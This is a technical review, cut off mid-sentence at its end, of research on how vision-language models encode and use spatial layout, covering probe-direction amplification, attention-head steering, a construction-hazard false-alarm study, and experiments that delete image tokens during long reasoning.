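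Neither set of deletion experiments tested left and right. The three-squares pictures would suit such a test because any colour can appear in any place, so nothing else in the scene hints at the answer. An experimenter could keep the squares' own tokens and delete a growing share of the background. The remaining background would not conflict with the squares' order, as it would if only the squares' tokens were swapped. If the model still answered correctly with no background, the squares' tokens and their places in the sequence would be enough, and the background would hold a second copy of the order that the model doesn't need.

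## Strengthening the layout signal to correct wrong answers

Swaps and removals are attempts to change correct answers. Cui and colleagues also tried to correct wrong answers about everyday photographs by adding the directions their position probes had learned. If the layout signal found with coloured squares also matters in cluttered scenes, this should correct some of these answers.

The amplification test is useful for natural photographs because it needs only the original image. Swaps need matched pairs, such as two street scenes that are identical except that a dog and a newspaper have changed places, and natural photographs rarely come in such pairs. Mirroring a photograph creates a partner for it, but also reverses everything else in the scene.

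### The procedure

1. Take COCO-spatial questions that the model answers correctly under the strict rule. Average the image tokens inside each object's bounding box, and train one linear probe to tell left from right and another to tell above from below.
2. Take the questions the model gets wrong.
3. Add α times the probe's weight vector wᵢ for each label i to every image token entering the backbone:

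xₜ → xₜ + α wᵢ for every image token t

4. Ask the question again in each order of the options that the model got wrong before. Count the failure as corrected only if all of these answers are now right with the same α.

The strength α ranges from 1 to 15. Step 3 doesn't require knowing where the objects are or what the correct answer is.

"Amplification" is a slightly misleading name for this, because adding the same vector to every token doesn't change the differences between tokens. The left side of the picture doesn't become more distinct from the right, so any benefit has to come from how the backbone processes the shifted tokens. Training a two-way probe pushes the weight vectors for its two labels in opposite directions, so adding both at the same strength would largely cancel them out. The paper's formula allows a separate strength for each direction, but its results list a single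 α.

A uniform shift might also just make the model more likely to output "left". That would fix errors where the true answer is "left" but create new ones where it is "right". Testing only the questions the model originally got wrong would miss these new errors.

### What each correction rate shows

The main test used 440 COCO-spatial questions. Gemma-3-4b got 208 wrong, and Qwen2-VL-2B got 176 wrong. The table shows the share of wrong answers corrected under increasingly strict conditions. The held-out row combines horizontal and vertical questions, and its Gemma figures come from a separate run on 394 questions.

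| How α was chosen | Gemma, probe | Gemma, random | Qwen, probe | Qwen, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best α for each question | 40.2% | 9.6% | 54.5% | 13.1% |
| One fixed α, same failures | 26.8% | 7.7% | 42.6% | 13.1% |
| One fixed α, held-out failures | 24% (15 of 62) | 11% (7 of 62) | 35% (18 of 52) | 17% (9 of 52) |
| α = 6, all questions re-run | 22.6% | – | 36.9% | – |

The first row is an upper limit, because choosing the best α for a question requires knowing its answer. For about half of Qwen's mistakes, some strength of these directions leads to the right answer. Random directions corrected far fewer mistakes when α was chosen the same way, so trying several values of α can't explain the result.

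Using a single α for all questions avoids choosing one for each question, but the researchers still picked it using the same failures they scored it on. They therefore repeated the test, choosing α on about 70% of the failures and scoring it on the rest. The probe directions corrected 22–38% of the remaining failures, depending on the model and axis. For Gemma's horizontal questions, the probe directions corrected 9 of 41 failures and random directions corrected 7, which is no real difference. For its vertical questions, the probe directions corrected 6 of 21 and random directions corrected none. In Qwen, the probe directions corrected twice as many failures as random ones on both axes (10 against 5 of 31, and 8 against 4 of 21).

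Cui and colleagues say that the held-out rates closely track the earlier ones, though Qwen's rate on horizontal questions fell from 47.2% to 32.3%. Across both models and axes, the probe directions corrected 33 of 114 held-out failures, and random directions corrected 16. This is good evidence that the probe directions have some effect of their own in natural photographs, but their advantage is about two to one, compared with more than three to one when α was chosen on the same failures used for scoring.

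None of these tests shows whether amplification makes a model more accurate overall. If a is the accuracy before amplification, f the share of failures it corrects and b the share of correct answers it breaks, then

accuracy afterwards = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

The paper's main results (0.72 for Gemma and 0.82 for Qwen) assume that b is zero. When the researchers re-ran all 440 questions at α = 6, amplification corrected about 65 of Qwen2-VL-2B's wrong answers and made 17 of its correct answers wrong, which raised accuracy from 0.600 to 0.709. Gemma's accuracy rose only from 0.527 to 0.536. Amplification mostly changed which questions Gemma got right, correcting about 47 answers and making 43 wrong.

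The full re-run has no comparison with random directions. It also doesn't show whether Qwen improved because it used layout better or because a bias towards one of the two words was corrected. Reporting how many answers were corrected and how many became wrong, separately for "left" and "right", would help distinguish these explanations.

Larger models made too few mistakes to give reliable correction rates. Amplification corrected 3 of 11 failures in Qwen2-VL-7B and 4 of 6 in Qwen3-VL-8B, while random directions corrected none. In Pixtral-12B, a fixed α corrected 12 of 44, compared with 1 for random directions. The Pixtral result is surprising because the strip swaps suggested that this model builds the order in its language backbone with little help from the encoder. Either Pixtral relies more on its encoder for photographs than for pictures of squares, or the added directions work other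 than by strengthening the encoder's layout signal.

### Transfer to other pictures and relations

If the probe directions encode order in general, they should also work on pictures and relations that the probes weren't trained on. Cui and colleagues tested this in Qwen2-VL-2B, with one fixed α for each probe. The random directions in the table could use the best α for each question, which gives them an advantage over the probe directions.

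| Probe trained on | Failures tested | Corrected | Probe trained on that task | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp, left/right | COCO, left/right | 48.1% | 47.2% | 16.0% |
| COCO, left/right | What'sUp, left/right | 32.4% | 43.2% | 11.7% |
| COCO, left/right | COCO, above/below | 33.3% | 35.2% | 1.9% |
| COCO, all four directions | COCO, all | 42.0% | 42.6% | 22.7% |

The transfer from What'sUp to COCO is the most convincing because it also worked with α chosen on other failures (46.9% against 6.2%). The two collections share few objects and backgrounds, so the directions can't depend much on either.

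Transfer from horizontal to vertical questions is harder to interpret. Cui and colleagues suggest that both axes share a component for "first" and "second". But the left-right probe was poor at telling above from below, and the method links "left" to "above" only by the order the researchers paired the labels in. If directions for the wrong axis work nearly as well as those for the right one, part of the benefit may not be specific to either axis. In the spatial-ID experiments of *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, by contrast, directions for the wrong axis had almost no effect on answers.

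Amplification worked better on What'sUp than on COCO. On the three-object composites, it corrected 45.5% of Qwen's held-out failures and 58.2% of Gemma's, compared with 0% and 12.7% for random directions. The researchers also tested two other pairs of relations on the original What'sUp photographs. For "on" and "under", a fixed α corrected 68.2% of Qwen's failures and 52.7% of Gemma's. However, the correct answer was "on" for 53 of Gemma's 55 failures, so simply pushing the model towards "on" could have produced the whole gain.

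For "in front of" and "behind", which they tested only in Qwen2-VL-2B, amplifying the layout signal corrected 76.4% of the failures, while random directions corrected 27.3%. On 20 held-out failures, the rates were 70% and 30%. The amplified signal may not represent depth, since the object in front usually appears lower in a tabletop photograph and the model could be using vertical position instead.

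### Side effects and a more selective method

Changing every image token could also damage answers to questions unrelated to layout. At α = 6, accuracy on seven general benchmarks (500 questions each) fell by an average of 2.3 points in both models. The largest drop was 5 points, on GQA for Qwen and on questions about diagrams for Gemma. For Gemma, the average drop exceeds the 0.9-point gain on COCO-spatial. At α = 3, accuracy fell by no more than 2 points on any benchmark, and about three quarters of the corrections remained. At α = 13, Qwen's accuracy on GQA fell by 16 points.

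A newer method, in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, changes far less of the model. It edits at most 1% of the attention heads in the language backbone:

h → h + α⟨h − μ, v⟩v

where h is a head's output, μ is its average output on training pictures, and v is a direction of length one that separates opposite answers, such as left and right. The term ⟨h − μ, v⟩ measures how far the output already leans towards one answer. With the chosen α of 2.75, this lean becomes 3.75 times as large, so the edit amplifies a difference between pictures, which adding a constant vector can't do.

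The researchers chose which heads to steer by swapping each head's output between pictures in which the two objects had traded places. Removing the highest-scoring heads showed how many each model depends on: one in Gemma3-4B, seven in Ministral3-3B and twelve in InternVL3.5-4B. They scored the method on entire test sets, so the results include any correct answers it made wrong. Average accuracy rose by 7.9 points in Gemma, 6.5 in Ministral and 1.4 in InternVL, which already scored 96.5%. Steering the same number of random heads did not reproduce the gains, and adding a fixed vector to the selected heads had almost no effect. On three general benchmarks, Gemma's F1 scores changed by at most 0.3 points on average, though Ministral and InternVL lost up to 1.9.

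The two Gemma results aren't directly comparable. Projective steering used μ and v computed on half of each dataset and was tested on the other half. Most of those pictures were simple shapes, rendered objects or controlled photographs, while COCO's scenes are more varied. The method also depends on the evidence the selected heads already carry. If a head's output is close to its average, the edit barely changes it, and if the output deviates in the wrong direction, the edit increases the deviation.

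### Missing, unused or overridden

The best remedy depends on why the model was wrong. The layout may be missing from its vectors, present but unused, or outweighed by other evidence. Let S be the score for answer A minus the score for answer B. For a pair of pictures in which moving one object changes the correct answer from B to A, write

S = b + Δr

where r is 0 before the move and 1 after it. Δ is the effect of the layout, and b covers everything else that favours one of the answers. The model chooses A when S is above zero.

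| | Can a probe read the layout? | Effect of moving the object (Δ) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No | About zero |
| Present but unused | Yes | About zero |
| Overridden | Yes | In the right direction, but too small to change the answer |

Unused and overridden layout differ only by degree, and we can't tell them apart from the model's answers alone. In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, for example, spatial directions could raise the score of the intended option without changing the model's choice. Zou and Marttinen found that a probe read the correct depth order far more often than the model gave it. This rules out missing information, but the depth information could have been either unused or overridden.

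Amplification can't settle the diagnosis either. It adds the same vector for every photograph, so the vector contains no information about the particular scene. But it could still correct some failures by making the model more sensitive to layout or by cancelling a bias in b.

Asking about two objects in both orders can reveal a bias. If a model's answers place the cup left of the plate and the plate left of the cup, one answer must be wrong. Cui, Yang and colleagues found that most of the remaining errors in their tests followed this pattern. The model may favour one word regardless of the picture, or it may have represented the layout but not kept the information about which object the question was about.

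### Bounding the share of unused evidence

Veikherman and colleagues estimated what share of errors occur even though the model has encoded the necessary evidence. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. They counted the evidence as present if a probe could locate the object and their rank-based readout supported the correct attribute. By this measure, the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

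A probe can miss evidence that is there, or arrive at the right attribute without it. Veikherman and colleagues therefore derived a lower bound on the true share of errors with encoded evidence, μ. Let q be the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence. Let q₋ be the same share after adding noise to the object in the picture. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Probe misses come from errors with evidence and errors without it. Leaving out the first group gives q ≥ (1 − μ) × P(miss | no evidence).
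2. Assume that the probe misses at least as often when the evidence is truly absent as it does after the noise, so P(miss | no evidence) ≥ q₋.
3. Combining the two gives q ≥ (1 − μ)q₋, and therefore

μ ≥ 1 − q/q₋

For LLaVA, q is 15.6%. The reported bound of 77.5% implies that the probe missed the evidence in about 69% of the errors once the picture was noisy. For Qwen, the bound is 61.0%. A similar argument gives an upper bound from pictures with everything around the object blurred, but the blurring barely improved detection, so this bound is not very informative.

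The lower bound depends on the assumption in step 2, which nobody can check directly. Suppose the encoder recognises a banana but loses its colour. "Yellow" might still rank above other colours because bananas are usually yellow, and the probe would wrongly report colour evidence. Noise that obscures the banana also removes this clue. The probe could then report no colour evidence more often on noisy pictures than on errors where the colour is absent, and the bound would be too high.

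The researchers also tested whether increasing the model's attention to the object would correct wrong answers. At every layer, they multiplied the unnormalised attention weights from the question to the object's tokens by about 7.4. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their diagnosis, although three quarters of the supposedly fixable errors remained. The change also made 4.7% of the previously correct answers wrong.

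These figures cover properties of single objects, so they shouldn't be read as estimates for spatial mistakes. Directing attention to one object's tokens may also work poorly for layout errors if much of the layout signal is in background tokens.

### A case of overridden layout on construction sites

*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) applied a similar three-way diagnosis to false alarms about excavators striking construction workers. The model was told to answer "HAZARD" if the visible worker was inside the machine's operating zone or close enough to be at risk, and "SAFE" otherwise.

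Zhou built 355 pairs of scenes by pasting the same cut-out worker near an excavator and far from it. Both positions were at about the same height in the picture, which limited how much the model could use vertical position as a cue. A third version of each scene had no worker. The score S is the model's preference for "HAZARD", so b is the average score with a distant worker and Δ is the increase when the worker moves closer.

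| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Far scenes called hazardous | 74% | 100% |
| Pairs with a higher score for the near scene | 79% | 73% |
| Average score with no worker | −0.79 | 4.77 |
| Increase from adding a distant worker | 1.48 | 3.26 |
| Further increase from moving the worker closer | 0.62 | 1.03 |
| Near/far separation by the model's score (AUROC) | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Near/far separation by a probe (AUROC) | 0.82 | 0.91 |

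Both models usually gave the near scene a higher score, so the layout had an effect. But adding a worker anywhere in the scene raised Qwen's score 2.4 times as much as moving the worker into danger did, and InternVL's 3.2 times as much. Removing the worker from far scenes cut Qwen's rate of hazard answers from 76% to 11%. The worker's distance made little difference, since Qwen still called 66% of scenes hazardous in the quarter with the most distant workers.

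Zhou attributes the false alarms to a learned association between danger and the joint presence of a worker and an excavator. That fits Qwen well, but InternVL gave even scenes without a worker an average score of 4.77 and called all of them hazardous, so an excavator and a prompt about danger were enough for it to report a hazard.

The evidence that the models had encoded the relation is weaker. The probe's input was an average over all tokens at one layer, and Zhou tested it only on scenes it hadn't seen in training. But placing workers far from the excavator probably put many of them near the edge of the picture, and a probe could learn to detect their position in the picture instead of the relation. On 140 unedited photographs, half of which showed a safety violation, Qwen's probe separated the two groups barely better than chance (AUROC 0.52). For real sites, the relation could be missing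 from the model's vectors or encoded in a form this probe can't detect.

The same caution applies to the breakdown of errors. In 58.6% of Qwen's false alarms, the probes found both objects and correctly indicated a distant worker. But the relation probe was only about 75% accurate overall, and a probe guessing at random would indicate a distant worker half the time. Bounds like those of Veikherman and colleagues would have been useful here, but Zhou did not compute them.

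Attempts to remove the bias at its source failed. Switching off the eight attention heads most associated with the relation narrowed the gap between near and far scenes by about 11% and left the scores of far scenes almost unchanged. Pushing the last token's vector away from a direction associated with false alarms also had almost no effect, and none of the individual neurons Zhou tested met the criteria for a source of the bias.

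Zhou compared every correction with simply raising the score required for a "HAZARD" answer, which would be a good control for amplification too. In Qwen, one method did better than raising the threshold. It pushed the last token's vector away from "HAZARD" only when the relation probe indicated a distant worker. The model then correctly cleared 58% of far scenes, compared with 36% for a higher threshold that caught the same share of real hazards. But this method relied on the probe, and using the probe's answer directly worked better. The probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on near and far scenes) was 0.75, compared with 0.68 for the steered model.

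No steering strength that Zhou tried changed InternVL's answers, and the averages in the table suggest why. Suppose an edit multiplied only the layout's effect by k, moving near and far scores apart around their midpoint. The average far score would drop below zero only when

k > 1 + 2b/Δ

This requires a factor of about 3.2 in Qwen and 16.6 in InternVL. When something else in the scene favours the wrong answer that strongly, reducing b is probably easier than strengthening the layout signal.

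## When long reasoning still depends on the image

Many current models write hundreds of words of reasoning before they answer. They compute the image tokens' keys and values once, before they start writing, and keep them in memory. Each new token can then attend to the image tokens, the question and everything written so far.

Spatial information can therefore move from the image tokens into the text. Once a model has written "from left to right: red, green, blue", it can answer the three-squares question from that sentence alone. Information can also pass into the vectors of text tokens without appearing in the words, as spatial IDs do. Deleting the image tokens partway through an answer leaves both the words and those vectors in place.

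### Attention to the image over time

Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, tracked attention in eight models: four sizes of Qwen3-VL (2B to 32B), three of InternVL-3.5 (4B to 38B) and Molmo2-8B. They tested the models on the image benchmarks WeMath (mathematics), LogicVista (logic), MMStar (a mix of perception and reasoning) and HallusionBench (yes/no questions designed to provoke visual mistakes). They prompted the models to describe their thinking briefly. For each token a model wrote, they added up the attention to all image tokens, then averaged over layers, heads and questions.

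In every model, attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declined, while attention to the model's own text kept growing. The decline appeared both in the average across layers and heads and in the highest value in any layer or head. Most of the attention to the image was in the middle layers, and it stayed low in the last layers throughout the answer.

In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) saw the same drift from image to text in Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. They also used GPT-4.1 to mark expressions of doubt in several models' reasoning, separating doubts about how the model had interpreted the image from doubts about its argument. Doubts about the argument peaked midway through the reasoning, while doubts about the image became steadily rarer. When the researchers hid essential details of the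 image behind a mosaic, both kinds of doubt became more common, but the models still rarely declined to answer.

Compared with answering directly, written reasoning raised average accuracy by 6.1 points in mathematics but lowered it by 4.6 points for locating objects and 4.8 for counting them. Jin and colleagues suggest that the extra steps may interfere with tasks that mainly require perception.

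### Why attention doesn't measure use

Part of the decline in attention is arithmetic. A fixed number of image tokens has to share the total with a growing number of text tokens. *Persistent Visual Memory* (2026) derives a limit from this. If the image tokens' combined weight before normalisation is at most β, and each of the t written tokens adds at least μ on average, then

image share ≤ β / (β + μt)

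With β = 100 and μ = 1, the image can receive at most 67% of the attention after 50 tokens and 25% after 300, even if the score of every image token stays the same.

A token with a high attention weight may still have little influence, because its value vector may contain little useful information. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, *RAVE* (2026) found that attention to the image fell while a noticeable share of attention stayed on the default system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", which has almost nothing to do with the task.

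The results of Sammani and Deligiannis clearly show that a model's attention to the image can be a poor guide to how much its accuracy depends on the image. Attention to the image followed a similar course on all four benchmarks, but deleting the image tokens at the same point reduced accuracy far more on some than on others.

### Deleting the image partway through

After the model had written 50, 100, 200 or 300 tokens, the researchers deleted the keys and values of all image tokens at every layer. The model then had to finish its answer from the text alone. The table shows accuracy, with the paper's "prompt token reduction" in brackets.

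| Model and benchmark | No deletion | After 50 | After 100 | After 200 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B, LogicVista | 51.6% | 27.9% (41.9) | 35.5% (40.3) | 46.0% (37.5) | 47.5% (28.2) |
| InternVL-3.5-38B, LogicVista | 55.1% | 43.5% (59.5) | 48.9% (44.0) | 54.0% (17.4) | 54.5% (6.5) |
| Molmo2-8B, LogicVista | 41.3% | 36.6% (59.4) | 39.3% (19.8) | 41.3% (2.6) | 41.3% (0.4) |
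| Qwen3-VL-32B, WeMath | 74.3% | 67.6% (29.8) | 70.3% (32.9) | 73.6% (17.3) | 73.9% (10.0) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, HallusionBench | 75.7% | 74.2% (53.1) | 75.5% (44.4) | 75.6% (4.6) | 75.6% (1.3) |
| InternVL-3.5-8B, HallusionBench | 70.6% | 69.4% (54.5) | 70.4% (11.7) | 70.6% (0.0) | 70.6% (0.0) |

Deleting the image after 50 generated tokens lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's score by nearly 24 points on LogicVista but only 1.5 on HallusionBench. Sammani and Deligiannis suggest that logic and mathematics problems require the image during intermediate steps, while HallusionBench questions mostly require it at the start. They conclude that models depend on the image mainly early in an answer, and recommend deleting it at around token 200 as the best general trade-off.

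Another possible explanation for the small loss on HallusionBench is that the question tokens had already collected enough information from the image before the model wrote anything. Deleting the image tokens just before the first written token would test this, but the earliest deletion on the image benchmarks was at token 50.

### How many answers the deletion reached

Many answers ended before the later deletion points, so deletion couldn't affect them. The reduction figures give some idea of how many. For n questions, where question i has Nᵢ image tokens and Tᵢ text tokens in its prompt,

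reduction = (1/n) Σ Nᵢ / (Nᵢ + Tᵢ)

The sum includes only answers that continued past the deletion point and were at most as long as they were without deletion. All other answers count as zero. Since the image makes up at most 100% of a prompt, a 40% reduction means that deletion reached at least 40% of the answers.

With deletion at token 200, InternVL-3.5-8B has a reduction of zero on HallusionBench and matches its baseline accuracy. Deletion probably affected none of its answers, so this result can't show that the image had stopped mattering. Molmo2-8B also returns to its baseline accuracy on LogicVista at token 200, but its reduction has dropped from 59.4% to 2.6%, which suggests that deletion affected only about 4% of its answers. Qwen3-VL-4B wrote an average of 109 tokens on HallusionBench, so most of its answers had probably ended by token 200 too.

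The Qwen3-VL-32B results on LogicVista are better evidence for early dependence. Moving the deletion from token 50 to token 200 lowered the reduction only from 41.9% to 37.5%, but raised accuracy by 18 points. Deletion at token 200 reached at least 37.5% of the answers and lowered overall accuracy by 5.6 points, so accuracy on the answers it reached fell by at most 15 points, compared with at least 24 points for deletion at token 50. Part of the recovery is therefore probably real, although answers longer than 200 tokens may belong to harder questions, where the model had fewer correct answers to lose.

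Deleting the image at token 300 still lowered this model's score by 4 points across all questions. Among answers long enough to reach that token, the drop could have been as large as 14 points. So some long answers still depend on the image late in the reasoning, though averaging over all questions makes the effect look small.

The reduction figure also combines how many answers reach the deletion point with how their length changes. For Qwen3-VL-32B on WeMath, the figure rises from 29.8% at token 50 to 32.9% at token 100, although every answer that reaches token 100 has also passed token 50. The earlier deletion must have made more answers run longer, so they counted as zero. It would be clearer to report accuracy with and without deletion for only the answers that passed each deletion point.

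Sammani and Deligiannis report that, on videos, removing the image tokens after Qwen3-VL has written 50 tokens does not reduce its accuracy. This holds on MMVU, a benchmark of expert-level questions, where all four model sizes stayed within a point of their baselines. But on MVBench, which tests understanding of events over time, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 62.5% for the 32B model and from 52.5% to 48.5% for the 4B model. The MVBench scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 questions, so the larger drop is around 11 answers.

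### Deleting the image from the last layers

Answer length matters less when researchers remove the image tokens from the last layers, because this takes effect before the model starts writing. The removal also stops the question tokens from attending to the image in those layers.

Removing the image from the last five layers lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-32B on LogicVista only from 51.6% to 51.1%. Removing it from the last ten lowered accuracy to 49.1%, and from the last 15 to 25.7%. The model must therefore get important information from the image in the five layers just before the last ten. On WeMath, accuracy stayed at about 74% with the image removed from the last ten layers and fell to 53.9% with it removed from the last 15.

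Qwen3-VL-2B's score on WeMath fell much more, from 57.1% to 39.3%, when the image was removed from ten layers, but ten layers are a larger share of a smaller model. Removing the image from more layers can also make answers longer. On HallusionBench, removing it from 15 layers increased Qwen3-VL-4B's average answer from 109 to 268 tokens and lowered its accuracy from 74.6% to 68.0%.

*Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) used the same kind of removal to compare short and long outputs. Single-token predictions tolerated losing the image at an earlier layer than captions and other longer outputs did. The paper attributes this to models using the image repeatedly as they write.

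### Single steps that look back

A model could generate most of an answer without using the image and still depend on it for a few words. An average over all the generated tokens would barely show that dependence.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens See Equally*, measured how much the image changes the prediction of each token:

Sₜ = KL(p(next token | image, text so far) ‖ p(next token | text so far))

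KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers to geometry problems, S was small for most tokens and large for a few. It was higher for numbers and geometric terms than for less informative words. Huang, Qu and colleagues had found a similar pattern in the 7B version by comparing each picture with a masked copy (*Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

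S measures only what the image adds beyond the text so far. If a model has already written that the red square is on the left, it may predict "left" again without the image. S would then be low, even though the information originally came from the image.

*ReMAP* (2026) replayed finished answers with blank images and counted how often the most likely next token changed. It changed for 14.82% of tokens in the first part of an answer and 2.50% in the last part. The paper divided every answer into the same number of parts, so long and short answers both count toward the last figure. This makes it better evidence of a decline than measuring accuracy after deleting the image at a fixed token count. But blanking the image still changed one in 40 tokens in the last part, and a single changed token can reverse a spatial answer if that token is "left" or "right".

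Two other papers report consistent results. *Look Again, Think Slowly* (2025) deleted the image tokens after the model had written varying numbers of tokens, and found that the deletion affected the next prediction much less as the answer grew longer. *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) found that attention to the image declined overall but occasionally peaked on relevant parts of it.

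### Before and after the model writes what it needs

A fixed token count is a crude way to choose when to remove the image, because by token 50 the model may have described the whole scene in one answer and still be restating the question in another. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) instead timed the removal by what the model had written.

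The pictures show coloured shapes in four quadrants. An earlier reply in the conversation correctly names the quadrant that contains, for example, the only red triangle. The model then has to count the blue objects in that quadrant. The text already gives the quadrant, but not the colours of the other objects in it.

In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, they stopped all further tokens from attending to the image at one of two points:

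- Just before the model wrote the first colour it needed, the block lowered accuracy by 16.7 points across 96 answers.
- Just after the model had written enough to determine the count, the block didn't change accuracy across 85 answers.

The later block also came closer to the end of the answer, so timing could explain part of the difference. Another comparison kept the timing fixed by blocking the image after token 64. Among answers that had already stated enough to answer the question, 42 were correct with or without the block. Among those that had stated nothing useful, the number correct fell from 27 to 23. When the question tokens also couldn't attend to the image, it fell from 62 to 29. The answers weren't assigned to these groups at random, but the results suggest that what a model has written matters more than how much it has written.

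They also replaced the image tokens' keys and values with those from a recoloured picture that had a different correct count. This made answers matching the new count more common when done before the model had written the colours, but not when done afterwards. Recolouring an object in an irrelevant quadrant lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, so disruption alone doesn't explain the effect of the early replacement.

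The written words don't contain everything the model has taken from the image. The researchers replayed the same 64 written tokens with the question tokens either able or unable to attend to the image, then blocked the image from token 65 on. Blocking it lowered the score by 6 points when the question tokens had been able to attend to the image and by 14 when they had not. When the replayed text had originally been written without that access, the drops were 16 and 36 points, respectively. The words were the same within each comparison, so the model's vectors for them must have differed. InternVL3-14B showed a similar effect of question access only in a version of the test without replayed text, when the researchers blocked the image at the start of the answer.

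Writing out reasoning can also make a model depend on the image for longer. Blocking the image after Qwen2.5-VL-32B had processed the question had no observed effect when the model answered directly, but lowered accuracy when it reasoned first. On TallyQA, a set of counting questions about photographs, reasoning was no more accurate than answering directly, and with the image blocked it was less accurate.

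None of these experiments separates object tokens from background tokens. If the background tokens supply the order of the three squares, removing them should matter more before the model has written that order down than afterwards.

### When the text and the image disagree

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether models detect that a picture has changed. They built 800 pairs of similar pictures, each with a question whose correct answer differs between the two. After a model had reasoned about one picture, they replaced it with the other, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", and let the model continue.

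Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking normally answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, but only 34.1% after the researchers swapped the image. Accuracy fell steadily as they kept more of the old reasoning. Versions trained for long reasoning usually did worse than ordinary ones. For Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, accuracy dropped by 48.3 points in the long-reasoning version and 17.9 points in the ordinary one. Accuracy was no better overall when the researchers swapped the image just after the model had, without prompting, written that it would check the image. Such a sentence is therefore poor evidence that the model will use the image, which also limits what Jin and colleagues' counts of these phrases can show.

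The models could still use the new image. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking's accuracy rose to 85.4% when it was asked in a separate user message to check the image again. Doubling the attention weights on image tokens raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%. The swap makes the image conflict with text that already includes an answer, so it shows that the models usually follow the text in such a conflict. It doesn't show that the image is unimportant when the two agree.

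*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) found that the image's influence can grow during the reasoning. It studied cases in which the reasoning led a model to the wrong option. At several points, the researchers kept the text fixed and compared each option's score with the original image to its average score with blank, blurred or unrelated images. The original image raised the correct option's score by 0.036 before the reasoning and by 0.074 at the end. The increase for the wrong option fell from 0.026 to 0.015, but the model still chose that option because of the text.

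A model can also be designed to keep using the image. *Visual Scaffolding* (2026) describes one that inserts blocks of image features into its reasoning as it writes. Replacing all the inserted features with features from other parts of the same picture lowered accuracy from 59.4% to 2.8% on a path task and from 55.5% to 2.4% on counting, although the original image was still available. When the researchers altered only one block in the middle of the reasoning, replacing all its features lowered accuracy on the path task by 34.4 points more than replacing half of them.

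## Testing the steps of a long answer

A model that reasons before it answers can fail at several steps. It may misread the image, assign a colour to the wrong object, lose track of which object the question is about, or run out of tokens before it reaches an answer. Deleting the image partway through the reasoning shows when the model still depends on it, but doesn't show which step failed.

### Easy judgments that are hard to combine

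*From Perception to Integration* (Xu, Tiwari and Zhang, 2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3.5 (4B and 9B) and two of Gemma 4 (E4B and 12B) on synthetic pictures. Four tasks each required one kind of judgment, and a "Composite" task required several together. The table shows the range of scores across the models when they answered without written reasoning.

| Task | Question | Correct | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
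| Feature binding | What colour is the outlined shape? | 98.0–99.9% | 25% |
| Number | Which side has more dots? | 72.4–86.5% | 50% |
| Spatial relation | Where is one outlined shape relative to another? | 89.5–100% | 25% |
| Hidden shape | Which complete shape is behind the cover? | 72.9–81.4% | 25% |
| Composite | Which side has more red circles? | 52.0–66.5% | 50% |

Each model averaged 87–91% on the four separate tasks, but the average on the Composite task was 58.6%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models have difficulty combining the judgments.

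Another possibility is that errors add up. Each side of a Composite picture has 8 to 12 partly hidden shapes, so the model has to recognise at least 16. At 80% accuracy per shape, it would get all 16 right in about 3% of pictures. Some mistakes wouldn't change which side has more red circles, but a few could when the counts are close. Running the Composite task with fully visible shapes would help separate the two explanations.

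The Composite pictures come in pairs with the same shapes in the same places but the colours distributed differently, which reverses the correct answer. Both pictures have the same total number of red shapes and the same total number of circles, so the model has to bind colour, shape and side to get both right. On average, the models got both right in 21.0% of pairs without reasoning and in 61.8% with it.

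Without reasoning, the models often gave the same answer to both pictures in a pair. Gemma-4-E4B was right on 52% of single pictures, but it got both pictures right in only 7% of pairs. If all its answers were "left" or "right", it must have given the same answer to both pictures in about 90% of pairs.

With reasoning, many runs reached the token limit without giving an answer. The last column below is calculated from the paper's figures, counting every unfinished run as wrong.

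| Model | Pairs correct, no reasoning | Pairs correct, reasoning | Unfinished runs | Correct among finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 26% | 67% | 38 of 200 | 160 of 162 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36% | 89% | 11 of 200 | 188 of 189 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 7% | 57% | 0 of 200 | 147 of 200 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 15% | 34% | 84 of 200 | 109 of 116 |

Three of the models were nearly always right when they finished answering, though the pictures they didn't finish may have been harder. Most of their remaining errors were missing answers. Only Gemma-4-E4B often finished with a wrong answer.

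### Reading and swapping the whole image

To see whether the model's vectors contained the answers to the four separate tasks, Xu and colleagues averaged all N image tokens at each layer,

v = (1/N) Σₜ hₜ

and trained a linear readout on v. A control readout used the question's tokens from a run without the picture. The image readouts worked at several layers for every task, though accuracy for colour and spatial relations varied more with depth. The control stayed near chance except on hidden shapes, where the list of options gives something away.

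Averaging loses any spatial arrangement that isn't encoded in the tokens' content, so the readout's success on spatial relations suggests that the content encodes some of that arrangement. The readout could succeed from a shape's position in the picture alone, without the model having encoded the relation, because a shape to the left of its reference also tends to be nearer the left edge.

The researchers then replaced all the image tokens at one layer with those from the other picture in a pair. They measured the margin m, the score of the other picture's correct answer minus that of the original one, and calculated

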